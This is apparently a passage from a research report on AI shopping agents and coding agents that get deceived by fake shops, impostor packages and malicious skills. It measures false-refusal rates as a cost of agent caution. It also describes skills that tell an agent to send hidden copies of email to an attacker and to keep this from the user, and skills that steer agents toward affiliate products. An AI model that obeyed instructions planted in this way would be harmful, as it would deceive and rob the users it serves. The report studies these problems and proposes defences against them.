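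Ordinary search engines also direct users to impostors. *AI makes it easier to code websites including ones that scam consumers* (McCarty Carino, 2026) describes a Google search for the hair care brand Davines. The top sponsored link led to a shop that falsely claimed to be the brand's official North American store.

A bad search result can also mislead models without any poisoning. ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026) describes a test in which researchers added an invented company to simulated search results that listed five real competitors. Six of the nine models recommended it in 94% to 100% of runs. Only the newest, Claude Fable 5, consistently left it out and explained that it couldn't verify the company.

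Asking the same model for Russell & Bromley bags with web search switched off could help settle the question. If it still gave the fake addresses, they would have to come from its training. The release mentions no such test, so for now the most likely explanation is that criminals built these shops to target people and ChatGPT passed them on.

### The Black Friday figures

CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (November 2026) warned that AI bots were "accidentally" steering shoppers to scammers' sites. Focal News' *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026) gives the figures behind the warning, which come from two companies.

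Podqi, which monitors intellectual property infringement, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and other AI tools where to buy particular brands. More than 18% of the answers drew on a fake, infringing or invalid website. Perplexity, for example, called us-stussy.com the official site of the clothing brand Stussy, whose real address is stussy.com.

The share of answers that would have led a shopper to a fake shop was probably well below 18%. An "infringing" site may be a real seller that misuses a trademark, and an "invalid" one may just not work. An answer can also draw on a bad site without recommending it. The rate also depends on which brands were chosen, and a company that sells brand protection is likely to know most about brands with many imitators.

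Even so, Podqi's figure is the closest thing to a real measurement of the first of the three chances, the chance that an impostor reaches the candidate set. If one in nine of those answers involved an impostor shop, impostors reached about 2% of all answers, the same share as in the invented example of a million errands.

The other company, the data aggregator Spokeo, counted 65 fake shops that copied 60 brands, including UGG, L.L. Bean and Converse. It counted the shops themselves, not how often AI tools recommended them, and other researchers have found far more:

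- ThaiCERT's *DoppelCart Fake Online Store Network Uses More Than 119,000 Domains* (2026) describes a single network that still had more than 105,000 active fake shops in September. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response team, stresses that domains are not victims.
- McCarty Carino reports that Netcraft found 100,000 AI-generated sites impersonating almost 200 brands.
- Silent Push's *GhostVendors Exposed* covers a network of more than 4,000 domains.

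ThaiCERT expects people to reach DoppelCart's shops through search results and advertisements, which shopping agents read too.

### One shopper's loss

In the clearest individual case, a reporter for the technology site Tom's Guide described a personal loss after following a link that an AI tool had recommended, according to Particle.news' *ChatGPT Returned Links to Convincing Fake Retail Sites*. In Tom's Guide's *I used ChatGPT to shop online*, the reporter writes that they now spend a few extra minutes checking any unfamiliar retailer an assistant suggests.

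The reporter, not an agent, followed the link, so the case documents a bad recommendation rather than an agent's failure at checkout. Landymore notes that asking an AI for suggestions is still much more popular than letting it make the purchase.

### A copied email connector

Companies use Postmark to send email from their software. Postmark has its own MCP server, which lets agents use the service, but had not published it on npm. In September 2025, somebody else published a package there called postmark-mcp. According to Postmark, the package's maker built trust over 15 versions, and the next version secretly copied users' emails to an outside server.

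Koi, the security company that discovered the copying, found that the impostor was Postmark's real code with one line added. An agent using the package would not have noticed, because its emails still went out. OSV, a public vulnerability database with no product to sell, describes the malicious version the same way in *MAL-2025-47604* (2025).

The harm is much less certain. Koi estimates that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day, but admits that this is guesswork. It assumes that 20% of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in use, and that these represented 300 organisations, each sending 10 to 50 emails a day.

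Other figures suggest that the estimate is too high. Paubox, which sells secure email, puts the total number of downloads at 1,643. The package had at least 16 versions, so that is about 100 downloads per version, and many of those could have come from automatic copies and security scanners. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. That gave the package only two days to win anyone's trust, although Koi describes a tool that developers had come to rely on.

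Neither Postmark nor Koi names a victim. The package was an impostor, and it did its harm through agents that sent email. But developers had to find and install it first, so the false name was meant to deceive people rather than agents.

Two packages from 2026 are harder to classify. On npm, a name can begin with a prefix that shows which organisation owns it, and the official MCP servers for the databases Postgres and Supabase have such prefixes. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) and OSV's *MAL-2026-5485* (2026) record that somebody registered mcp-server-postgres and mcp-server-supabase without them. A person or a model could easily leave the prefix out. Both packages sent the computer's name to an outside server as soon as someone installed them. The address that the Supabase copy contacted included "canary" and "log", so whoever made the copy may have been measuring how often people or agents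 make this mistake.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

A much larger campaign took place on ClawHub, the registry for the personal assistant OpenClaw. ClawHub's packages are also called skills, but unlike Alexa's, they consist of written instructions, often with scripts, that the agent reads and carries out on the user's computer.

The company Koi checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub around the start of February 2026 and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of which it attributed to a single campaign (*ClawHavoc*, 2026). By 16 February, the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had counted 824 malicious ones. The table shows the main groups of names among the first 341.

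| What the names suggested | Malicious skills |
|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency wallets and trackers | 111 |
| YouTube tools | 57 |
| Yahoo Finance or trends on X | 51 |
| Bots for the prediction market Polymarket | 34 |
| ClawHub itself, misspelled or with extra characters | 29 |
| Software updaters | 28 |
| Google Workspace | 17 |

Many of these were not strictly impostors. A name like "wallet-tracker" describes a task without implying that a particular company made the skill. The skills named after ClawHub, Yahoo Finance or Google Workspace came closer, because a user could mistake them for the real company's work.

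Most of the skills in the main campaign contained instructions to first install another program, which was malware. On Macs it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals passwords, browser data and files, and targets more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

Security companies disagree about who was supposed to follow these instructions. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* describes them as a trick played on users. Koi's examples support that view, since they tell the reader to visit a page, copy a script and paste it into Terminal on a Mac. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, writes that the text instructed the agent to run the command. An agent with access to a command line could run it as easily as its user could, and the attacker would gain either way. But the wording follows a trick that criminals already used on people,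 so it is weak evidence that the instructions were written for agents.

Koi counted uploads, not thefts, so the number of victims is unknown. Koi and Palo Alto Networks both sell protection against such packages, and they are not independent sources because Palo Alto Networks now lists Koi's software among its products.

After the first reports, ClawHub began to scan skills for malware. Between February and May, Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that the scans had not blocked. Two posed as assistants for TradingView, a service for traders, and installed software that steals passwords. A third had 22 megabytes of padding in one file, which made the file too large for many scanners to process.

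The remaining two were built for agents. One, money-radar, presented itself as an adviser on financial products. Before answering any financial question, the agent had to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server and then recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time. The other, letssendit, had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet before a new token launched. The operator could buy the token cheaply first and sell it later to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for real demand.

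These two skills are good evidence that people now design frauds around agents, but neither was an impostor, because neither pretended to be somebody else's product.

### How common are malicious skills?

Estimates of the share of skills that are malicious differ by a factor of more than 100. *SkillGate* (2026) cites a count of 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub, about a fifth of those listed. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a scan that found 400 malicious skills among about 150,000 in seven registries. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest share, based on two registries that collect skills from public projects on GitHub.

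| Source | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillGate's citation | ClawHub | 1,184 | About 20% |
| Koi, first count | 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, 16 February | Over 10,700 on ClawHub | 824 | Just under 8% |
| MalSkills | About 150,000 in seven registries | 400 | 0.27% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 in two registries | 157 | 0.16% |

The high figures come from one young registry in the middle of an attack. They also count uploads, so the same skill can be counted many times. *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub by hand. It counted every copy separately, and its researchers didn't have time to review everything their detector had flagged. *MalSkillBench* (2026) traced 703 malicious skills from ClawHub to a few large campaigns, and most of the skills were conventional malware in a new format.

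Liu and colleagues set a stricter standard. In January 2026, they searched their 98,380 skills for suspicious patterns. They then ran the 4,287 matches in an isolated environment with fake passwords. Two researchers reviewed the 762 that behaved suspiciously and counted a skill only if both judged it malicious. That left 157, and the registries have since removed them all.

Of the 157, 85 were impostors from a single publisher. They imitated 85 brands in 15 industries, including finance and healthcare. In each one, the publisher included the same 26 lines, promising that the user's credentials would never be sent anywhere. All 85 installed code from the attacker's server. Another attacker copied a genuine skill for PowerPoint files almost word for word, but added three lines that had the agent run a "backup" script, which secretly uploaded the user's files.

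Sixteen other skills worked mainly by overriding the agent's normal instructions. An email skill, for example, included instructions to send the attacker a hidden copy of messages and not to mention it in conversation. These skills are designed to change what an agent does after someone installs them, not which skill it chooses.

The figure of 157 is a minimum. The researchers rechecked a tenth of the candidates they had not confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks, which suggests they missed about 80 in all. Another 93.2% of the rechecked candidates contained triggers that had not gone off during the 60-second test. If every unconfirmed skill with such a trigger were malicious, which is unlikely, the total share of malicious skills would be about 4% instead of 0.16%.

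Hu and colleagues also take the study as evidence that malicious tools are rare. They inspected 200 real tools that scanners had flagged and found nothing explicitly malicious. But a small share of a large registry can be a lot of skills. Liu and colleagues later counted 12.6 times as many skills as in January. If 0.16% of those were malicious, there would be about 2,000. Screening also misses some, since 262 of the malicious skills in *MalSkills* came from three registries that already claimed to check for them.

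### How much of this was built for agents?

The table applies the three checks to the main cases.

| Case | Aimed at | Documented loss | Does the source sell a remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell & Bromley and Dunelm copies | People | Undelivered orders, no total | Ask Silver promotes its free checker |
| The fake Stussy shop | Probably people | None reported | Yes |
| Tom's Guide reporter | People | Yes, for one person | No |
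| Copy of Postmark's connector | People, who installed it for agents | Copied emails, no named victim | Koi does, Postmark doesn't |
| ClawHub campaign | Mostly people | No count of victims | Yes |
| 85 imitations of brands | Probably people | None reported | No |
| 16 skills that override instructions | Agents, after installation | None reported | No |
| money-radar and letssendit | Agents, but not impostors | None reported | Yes |

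Nearly all the impostors in this record were fakes that people could have fallen for without any AI. Fewer attacks clearly depended on agents, and most of those didn't rely on a false identity. The 16 skills make up 10% of the total in Liu and colleagues' data, or 15% with another eight that combined both methods.

None of these cases shows an attacker adjusting a name or description until agents preferred the impostor to the real thing, as researchers have done in the laboratory. Criminals may not need to do this yet. On ClawHub, dozens of near-identical uploads and a false installation step were enough to build a large campaign.

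It could also be because nobody would notice. The scans looked for stolen data, suspicious code and hostile instructions. They would probably miss a description tuned to appeal to agents, because it can look as innocent as a genuine one. The record is therefore good evidence that agent-directed impostors have not become a large and obvious problem, but some could exist undetected.

### Why losses through agents are hard to count

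Fake shops rarely take enough from one person to cause a fuss. Bolster's *One Kit, Two Industries* points out that a $100 order that never arrives often doesn't lead to a disputed card payment, let alone a police report. Shoppers expect clothes to take one to three weeks, and by then the shop may have gone. (Bolster sells protection for brands, but this point doesn't depend on its data.)

Official figures seem to support this. *Black Friday Scam* (Vielma, 2024) puts British losses to online shopping fraud between November 2023 and January 2024 at more than £11.5 million, from over 16,000 reports with an average loss of £695. That average is far more than most people spend on a pair of shoes, so many smaller losses probably went unreported.

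Even a busy fake shop that got all its customers from AI would barely affect such a total. If it had 300 visitors a day and 2% of them placed a £60 order, it would take £360 a day, or about £11,000 a month, while the British reports came to nearly £4 million a month. Victims who complain to a bank also have little reason to mention that a chatbot suggested the shop, and if an agent did the shopping, they may not know how it found the seller.

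Losses through tools are even harder to trace. A thief may use a stolen password months later, on a different service, and the victim would have to connect the theft to one of many skills on the computer. Download counts don't help much, because they don't measure what a package stole.

The companies that run the agents have better information. OpenAI could look up how often ChatGPT displayed the fake shops before it removed them, and perhaps how many people clicked, but it couldn't see what those people then bought on another site. When an agent pays through its maker's payment service, the company can link the request, the search results, the seller and any later complaint. Losses should therefore become easier to count as agents do more of the buying, provided that the companies publish the figures.

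## What can the agent check before it pays or logs in?

An agent can still prevent a loss just before it submits a password or a payment if it has something reliable to check. ScamWorld's fake sites had warning signs besides their addresses, but on a careful copy of a login page, the address may be the only warning sign.

Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues (2026), in *CredLeakBench*, tested agents on copies of this kind. They invented 15 services, including banks, shops and health providers, and gave each one an official address and a login page. Every test with a fake login had a twin with the genuine one, and for most of the fakes only the address differed. The fakes used eight warning cues:

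- a misspelled address
- the wrong ending
- a lookalike letter
- the service's name in front of somebody else's domain
- a bare numerical address
- one service's page on another's site
- an unencrypted connection
- a certificate warning, which browsers display when they can't confirm a site's identity

In 512 of the tests, the user gave the agent a link and told it to sign in. In another 256, the agent had the user's account data and sorted an inbox in which one email contained a login link. The researchers counted a leak only if the agent submitted some of the user's data, and a false refusal whenever it submitted nothing on a genuine site.

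| Model | Leaks when told to sign in | False refusals when told to sign in | Leaks while sorting email | False refusals while sorting email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% |
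| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.7% | 12.8% | 41.4% | 45.3% |

GPT-5.6 Luna fell for only 6% of the fake login and card forms in ScamWorld, but leaked data in about half of these tests when told to sign in. The missing warning signs and the user's direct order to log in probably explain much of the difference. After submitting a password, agents tended to fill in a second page asking for identity and financial details.

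The averages for signing in include tests in which the agent had help checking the address. Without any help, leak rates ranged from 31.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 86.5% for Qwen. But the services were fictional, so the models couldn't have learned the real addresses in training and had no way to tell when an address had the right name but the wrong ending. The results therefore apply better to a small credit union than to a famous bank.

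### Comparing the address with the real one

The most effective help was to give the agent the service's official domain and tell it to compare it with the page's domain before entering a password. With this help, GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell from 71.9% to 22.4%, and the share of genuine logins it completed rose from 75.0% to 98.4%. Five of the seven models improved on both measures. General advice to act safely and use good judgement did little, and Claude Opus 4.8 leaked slightly more with it than without it.

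Most safety measures make an agent more hesitant on genuine pages as well as fake ones. For example, when the user sounded suspicious of the link, GPT-5-mini's leaks fell from 59.9% to 9.4%, but its false refusals rose from zero to 46.9%. Knowing the official domain can reduce both errors because the agent can use it to recognize the genuine page and reject the fake.

The comparison failed on unencrypted pages because the models matched the site's name but overlooked the lack of encryption. The name was correct, but the address began with "http" instead of "https", so anyone controlling the network between the agent and the site could read the password. When told to sign in, the models leaked data on 81% to 94% of these pages.

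This is a weakness, but an unencrypted page at the right address is not an impostor in the usual sense. Without the unencrypted pages and certificate warnings, the average leak rate for the six kinds of false address ranges from about 12% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 75% for Llama.

The best models may do even better when they know the official domain. One fake in eight was an unencrypted page, so an agent that leaked passwords on all of those and no others would score 12.5%. With the official domain, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 12.5% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 12.0%, so they probably gave almost no passwords to a wrong address.

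Llama still leaked data in 71.9% of cases when it was given the official domain, and in 62.5% when it had a tool that compared the domains for it. Instructing a model to check, or even giving it a tool that returns the right answer, helps only if the model does the check and acts on the result.

### When nobody asked the agent to log in

Agents leaked much less while sorting email, but they also left between 44% and 88% of the genuine logins undone. The benchmark counts these as false refusals, and Ahmed and colleagues treat them as lost usefulness. That is debatable, because a user who asks for help with an inbox may not want the agent to sign in to a bank.

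The official domain also helped here, reducing GPT-5.6 Luna's leaks from 43.8% to 15.6% and its false refusals from 87.5% to 31.2%. A stricter rule about where the agent could release data reduced Gemini 3.6 Flash's leaks from 16.7% to 6.2%, but raised its false refusals from 31.2% to 87.5%.

After rejecting a phishing link, an agent may still have a real task to complete, such as paying a bill. The researchers therefore built 672 cases in which a phishing email concerned something the user really had to do, and the genuine address was available elsewhere. To recover, the agent had to ignore the link, find the genuine site and log in there without leaking anything. Recovery rates ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 27.7% for GPT-5-mini.

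GPT-5-mini recovered in 38.1% of cases when the account record contained the full login address, but in only 17.3% when it had to find the domain in an old email. Claude Opus 4.8 never recovered, but it leaked nothing, and in a slightly larger set of 768 cases it raised the problem with the user 722 times, which many people would be happy with. In 35 cases, Qwen logged in to the genuine site but also gave data to the fake one, a failure that a simple success rate would not show.

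### Leaving the comparison to software

Software can compare two addresses without a language model, as password managers have long done. When a user saves a login on their bank's real site, the password manager stores the site's domain with it. If an agent later opens a copy of the login page on a different domain and asks for the password, the password manager checks the browser's address against the stored domain and fills in nothing because they don't match.

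Even if the page fools the model, the model can't give away the password because it never has it. A misspelling, a wrong ending or a lookalike letter makes the address a different string of characters, so the software doesn't have to detect the trick.

MacRumors' *1Password for Claude Lets AI Log In Without Seeing Your Passwords* (2026) reports the July launch of a product that lets Claude log in to websites without seeing the user's passwords. Claude sends 1Password a request that identifies the site and gives a reason for logging in. 1Password treats the request as untrusted and uses it only to find matching logins. The user approves one of them in a separate app, and 1Password fills it in only if the page matches the website saved with the login. Claude stops reading the page until 1Password has submitted the form, and then receives only the result of the login attempt.

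Google Chrome's agent similarly has no direct access to stored passwords, and it asks the user before the browser's password manager signs in (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*).

Tests of binding for agents are still small. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested their own company's product, which binds access keys for online services. In 16 checks, a key for GitHub worked at GitHub, and no key reached the unrelated sites they tried. One connection failed because the service expected its key in a different part of the request, but this exposed nothing. They didn't test whether a site could obtain a key by redirecting the request.

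Binding has gaps even for sites the user knows. By default, 1Password can offer a login on other subdomains of the same site, so an attacker who controlled one of them might receive it. An agent that has the password in its instructions can type it anywhere. The user can also override the protection. When 1Password doesn't suggest the right login, its help page recommends changing the saved address to match the page the user is on. That is good advice if the bank has moved its login page, but a user fooled by a fake page would follow it too.

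### Shops the user has never used

A larger weakness is that this check doesn't work on a first visit. If the user has never bought from the shoe brand's store, the password manager has no stored address to compare with the fake one. The fake shop may offer to create an account, and the password manager will then save the impostor's address as the right one for that login.

People use the same payment card at many shops, so the software can't tie a card to one domain or reject a shop just for being new. 1Password's *Manage autofill confirmation prompts* describes an optional setting that requires the user to confirm before a card is filled in on any website. The user can then object, but the prompt doesn't show who owns the shop.

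Binding thus works best for passwords, where the ScamWorld agents were already most careful, and does least for payments to new shops, where they were most often fooled. To use it for a first purchase, an agent needs an outside record of which company owns which address, which merchant identity schemes aim to provide. Without that record, the agent has to estimate whether the shop is genuine.

### Blocklists

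A blocklist is a list of known bad addresses that a browser checks before opening a page. Looking up an address is fast and needs no judgement from the model, but somebody has to find the bad site first.

Wu and colleagues cite *7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025), which followed 286,237 phishing addresses for five months and checked the pages every half hour. Google Safe Browsing listed 18.4% of them, after an average of 4.5 days. Half of the sites had disappeared within 5.5 hours of the researchers' first visits, and about 84% were gone in less time than Google's average delay.

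These figures may understate the protection people get. The researchers used the version of the list that other programs can download, and Parker says Chrome also scans pages in real time with Safe Browsing and an AI model on the device. The figures also come from phishing pages, which may last only a few hours. A fake shop has to stay open long enough to take orders, which gives a blocklist more time to catch it, but buyers also take longer to realise something is wrong.

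Fast detection matters because victims arrive early. *Sunrise to Sunset*, a 2020 study, found that the average phishing attack spanned 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last and was detected about nine hours after the first.

User reports help blocklists catch many more phishing pages. In *PhishLang* (2024), researchers reported phishing pages to the blocklists that had missed them, then checked again for up to a week. Google's coverage of one evasive type rose from 35% to 73%, and Microsoft SmartScreen's coverage of another rose from 18% to 86%. An agent that recognises a fake shop could also report it to protect later visitors.

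An agent should still refuse any site on a blocklist, since checking takes almost no effort. But a site's absence from the list is very weak evidence that it is safe.

### Rules in the agent's instructions

Developers can also write rules into the system prompt, the instructions an agent receives before the user's request. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) tested 10 such prompts on 11 models. The models decided whether to follow the links in 2,000 invented emails, half of which linked to real phishing sites.

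GPT-4o-mini let through fewer than 1% of the phishing emails when the prompt put security first, and 97% when it emphasised efficiency. With the security-first prompt, the models together let through 7% of the phishing emails but also blocked 57% of the genuine ones.

A more specific rule, to check whether the sender's domain matched the link's domain, looked much better. With this rule, GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of the phishing emails and blocked only 3.8% of the genuine ones.

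Litvak found that GPT-4o-mini caught 30.1% of 73 phishing emails in which the sender's address and the link used the same domain, which an attacker can register for about $10 a year. The rule also led GPT-4o-mini to block 72 of 100 genuine emails that linked to another company's site, for example to a shared document.

The rule in CredLeakBench also compared two domains, but it worked much better because one of them came from a source the attacker couldn't change. Litvak's rule compared two things the attacker had written. An agent that checks whether a shop's name matches its address has the same weakness, since the owner of a fake shop chooses both.

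Telling the models to look for anything else suspicious helped only some of them. With that instruction, GPT-4o-mini caught 76.7% of the matching-domain emails and blocked 8.2% of the genuine ones, while Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 95.9% but blocked 67.6% of the genuine ones. Some models also made up reputations for unfamiliar sites. For example, Grok 4.1 linked one attacker's domain to Chevrolet's official dealer network in Brazil.

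Litvak concludes that models need outside facts, such as the age of a domain. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) offers some support for this, finding that blocklists caught domains registered for phishing a median of 16.3 days after registration. But the average was 206 days, so some attackers use much older domains. Honest new shops also start with young domains, so a recent registration is a reason for the agent to look more closely but not a reason to refuse.

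### A separate checking model

A developer can give the decision to a second model that isn't carrying out the errand. This should help, because the models in ScamWorld recognised nearly all the scams when their only task was to judge the site.

Before each action, Chrome uses a second model, the User Alignment Critic, to check whether the action serves the user's goal. The critic can veto the action. It receives only a description of the action, never the raw page, so text on the page can't instruct it directly. This protects well against injected instructions, but if the user wants shoes, buying them from a fake shop still appears to serve that goal. Chrome also limits the agent to sites relevant to the task, but this doesn't exclude a fake shoe shop.

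A checker that reads the page has more evidence, but the impostor wrote that evidence. The checker may do better if it also gets facts from other sources, such as the domain's age or the user's past purchases.

Even an accurate checker will be wrong about most of the shops it flags if fake shops are rare. The share of alarms that are real is:

real share = f × c ÷ (f × c + (1 − f) × a)

Here f is the share of shops that are fake, c is the share of fakes that the checker catches, and a is the share of genuine shops that it wrongly flags. In ScamWorld, c averaged 97% and a averaged about 4%.

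If one shop in 1,000 is fake, 100,000 shops include 100 fakes, and the checker flags 97 of them. It also flags 4% of the 99,900 genuine shops, which is 3,996. So 97 of its 4,093 alarms are correct, or about 2.4%. The table shows how this share depends on the two uncertain numbers.

| Share of shops that are fake | Real alarms if 4% of genuine shops are flagged | Real alarms if 0.1% are flagged |
|---|---|---|
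| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.4% | 49% |
| 1 in 100 | 20% | 91% |
| 1 in 50 | 33% | 95% |

Two of the six models ScamWorld tested raised no false alarms, but the test included only 53 genuine sites. A model that wrongly flags 2% of genuine shops would have about a one-in-three chance of flagging none of the 53. Researchers would need to test a checker on thousands of genuine shops to show that its false-alarm rate is below 0.1%.

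A developer can also reduce false alarms by checking only shops whose addresses the user hasn't already saved. Suppose 90% of errands go to saved shops, and all the fakes are among the rest. If the checker runs only on the remaining 10,000 errands, it still catches 97 fakes but raises 396 false alarms instead of 3,996, so about one alarm in five is real.

A false alarm wastes a few seconds if the agent responds by looking up the company or trying another shop. But if the agent abandons the purchase, the user loses 40 good offers for every fake avoided.

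### Asking the user

The agent's remaining option is to ask the user for approval. Most evidence on whether people read such requests comes from programmers, whose coding agents ask permission to run commands.

Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic also tested people with dangerous commands. Hyrax, a software blog, reports that the participants stopped 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), while an automatic checker stopped 937 (89%). The participants blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these results while arguing for automatic review, so an independent test would be useful.

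Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar prompts, especially under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do.

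Shoppers might pay more attention, because they approve a few purchases a week, not hundreds of commands a day, and can understand a price more easily than a line of code. Hyrax also reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, so people do seem to read some requests. Some of those rejections must reflect preference rather than a safety concern. Nobody has measured how often people stop an agent's purchase from a fake shop.

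Paying attention doesn't help users if the approval screen leaves out the relevant facts. Some products have asked users only whether to allow an action, with no context, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Listing the items, the total and the card is better, but a fake shop can get all three right, so users also need to know who will receive the money to catch an impostor.

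For the running shoes, a useful confirmation would show only the shop's domain, because an attacker can put a famous name elsewhere in the address. It would also show that the user has never bought there, that the domain is 12 days old and that the agent found it through an advertisement. It should include any doubts the agent had, since the agents in ScamWorld often kept theirs in their reasoning and didn't tell the user. The browser or payment service should supply the facts about the domain, because an agent fooled by the fake shop may describe it as genuine.

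Showing the user only the domain probably isn't enough. The Norwegian survey found that many people don't always check it, and someone who doesn't know the brand's real address can't tell whether the one on the screen is wrong. The agent can also say that the shop is new to the user, which they can understand without knowing the real address.

The timing of the question may matter too. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming steps during a long task reduced completion time by 13.54% compared with confirming only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred confirming along the way. The tasks weren't about fraud, but an agent could ask about an unfamiliar shop when it picks one, before it fills the cart and the user starts to think of the shoes as bought.

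1Password's prompt is safer than a payment screen because its domain check still applies if the user approves without reading. With a new shop, the user's answer may be the only protection, so the agent shouldn't ask unnecessarily. In the base-rate example, a checker that examined every shop would raise about 41 false alarms for each real one. Users who had dismissed that many warnings would be close to the point at which Anthropic's testers were missing 95% of the dangerous commands. A checker that examined only unfamiliar shops would raise about four false alarms for each real one.

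## What can registries, payment systems and the law do?

An agent often can't tell from a page who owns an unfamiliar shop or tool, so it depends on organisations that know more. A registry decides which names publishers may use, and a payment company knows where the money goes. Courts and regulators can take a name away from an impostor or decide who covers the loss, but usually only after the harm is done.

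### What does a registry's check prove?

| Check | What it proves | What an impostor can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Name-similarity rule | No older name is nearly the same | Add a word, or take a brand that isn't listed yet |
| Reserved name | Nobody outside the registry controls it | Choose another name |
| Proof of domain ownership | The publisher controls that domain | Prove ownership of a lookalike domain |
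| Signed release | It came unaltered from the holder of a particular key | Sign a harmful release |
| Review before listing | The reviewer found no reason to refuse it | Change the tool afterwards |
| Removal after reports | Nothing about the tools that remain | Upload it again under a new name |

The npm registry ignores punctuation when it compares names, so nobody can register "reactnative" while "react-native" exists. A broader rule blocks any name that is within a small edit distance, or number of single-character changes, of an existing one. The MCP Registry promises to do this automatically in a copy of its FAQ, but the wording doesn't make clear whether it does so yet.

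An edit-distance limit, which blocks names within a set number of edits of an existing one, misses added words unless it is set so high that it also blocks unrelated names. Turning "youtube" into "youtube-login" takes six edits, and six edits can turn any six-letter name into any other six-letter name. The rule also needs a genuine name to compare with. Postmark hadn't published its connector on npm, so there was no original there to compare postmark-mcp with.

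Reserving names could work well against the packages that models invent. The models Churilov tested repeatedly invented the same small set of names, so even a short list would cover much of the traffic to invented packages. Volunteers can't easily do this. In *Slopsquatting for the common good*, a discussion on the Python language's forum, one participant warned that registering many names to keep attackers out breaks PyPI's rules, and advised asking its administrators to prohibit the names instead. Another objected that anyone who reserved every name beginning with "mcp-" would have to decide which honest projects could use one.

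The official MCP Registry, which is still in preview, links each name to its publisher. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, a developer who signs in with the GitHub account "alice" can publish only under names that begin with io.github.alice. The owner of example.com can publish under com.example, the domain written backwards, after proving control of the domain. To do this, the owner generates a pair of cryptographic keys, puts the public key in the domain's DNS records or in a file on its website, and signs the login with the private key. The registry then fetches the public key to check the signature.

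Only someone who controls microsoft.com can publish a tool under com.microsoft, but the owner of a lookalike domain can pass the same test for their own domain. For example, the official Model Context Protocol documentation is at modelcontextprotocol.io, and there is also a copy at modelcontextprotocol.net. Whoever controls the second domain could publish under net.modelcontextprotocol, and the registry would correctly confirm that they own it. (Nothing suggests that the copy is harmful, and it may belong to the same project.) So an agent still has to know which domain belongs to the company the user meant.

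According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the registry checks who controls the name of a tool that runs on a remote server, but not who controls the server's address. The registry also leaves code scanning to others. It is designed for agents to get their tools from marketplaces that copy its listings, so the verified name helps only if the marketplace passes it on.

A digital signature on a release stops an outsider from replacing a genuine package, but it wouldn't have stopped postmark-mcp. The same publisher released the clean versions and the one that copied emails, so every signature would have been valid.

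An impostor is removed only if somebody notices it. ClawHub, where hundreds of malicious skills appeared in early 2026, lets signed-in users report impersonation and trademark misuse, according to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*. When the MCP Registry removes a server, it normally marks the entry as deleted but keeps the details available, and each marketplace decides whether to drop its own copy. The registry also won't remove a server just because it does the same thing as another, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation. This rule protects honest competitors, but it means a complaint about a working fake has to show more than duplicated function.

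### Payment schemes identify the agent, not the shop

Shops also worry about identity, because an automated visitor may be a customer's agent or a criminal testing stolen cards. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol addresses this problem. According to VentureBeat, Visa vets an agent and gives it a unique key, which the agent uses to sign its visits to shops. The shop rebuilds the signed text and checks the signature against the agent's public key, according to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*. The agent can also carry a one-time card token.

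A copy of Visa's introduction to the code lists three questions that a shop must answer: whether the agent is legitimate, whether it acts for a specific user, and whether that user gave it valid instructions to buy. The agent gets no corresponding information about the shop, so a fake shop can take the money whether it performs these checks correctly or skips them.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which it unveiled in September 2025, is more elaborate. It uses mandates, signed records of what the user has allowed. For the running shoes, with the user's phone put away, the process described in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* would work roughly like this:

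1. The user approves limits, such as the brand, the size and a maximum of $120, on a screen that ordinary software controls, not a language model. The resulting "open" mandates name the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
2. The agent finds a shop and fills a cart. The shop signs the final checkout.
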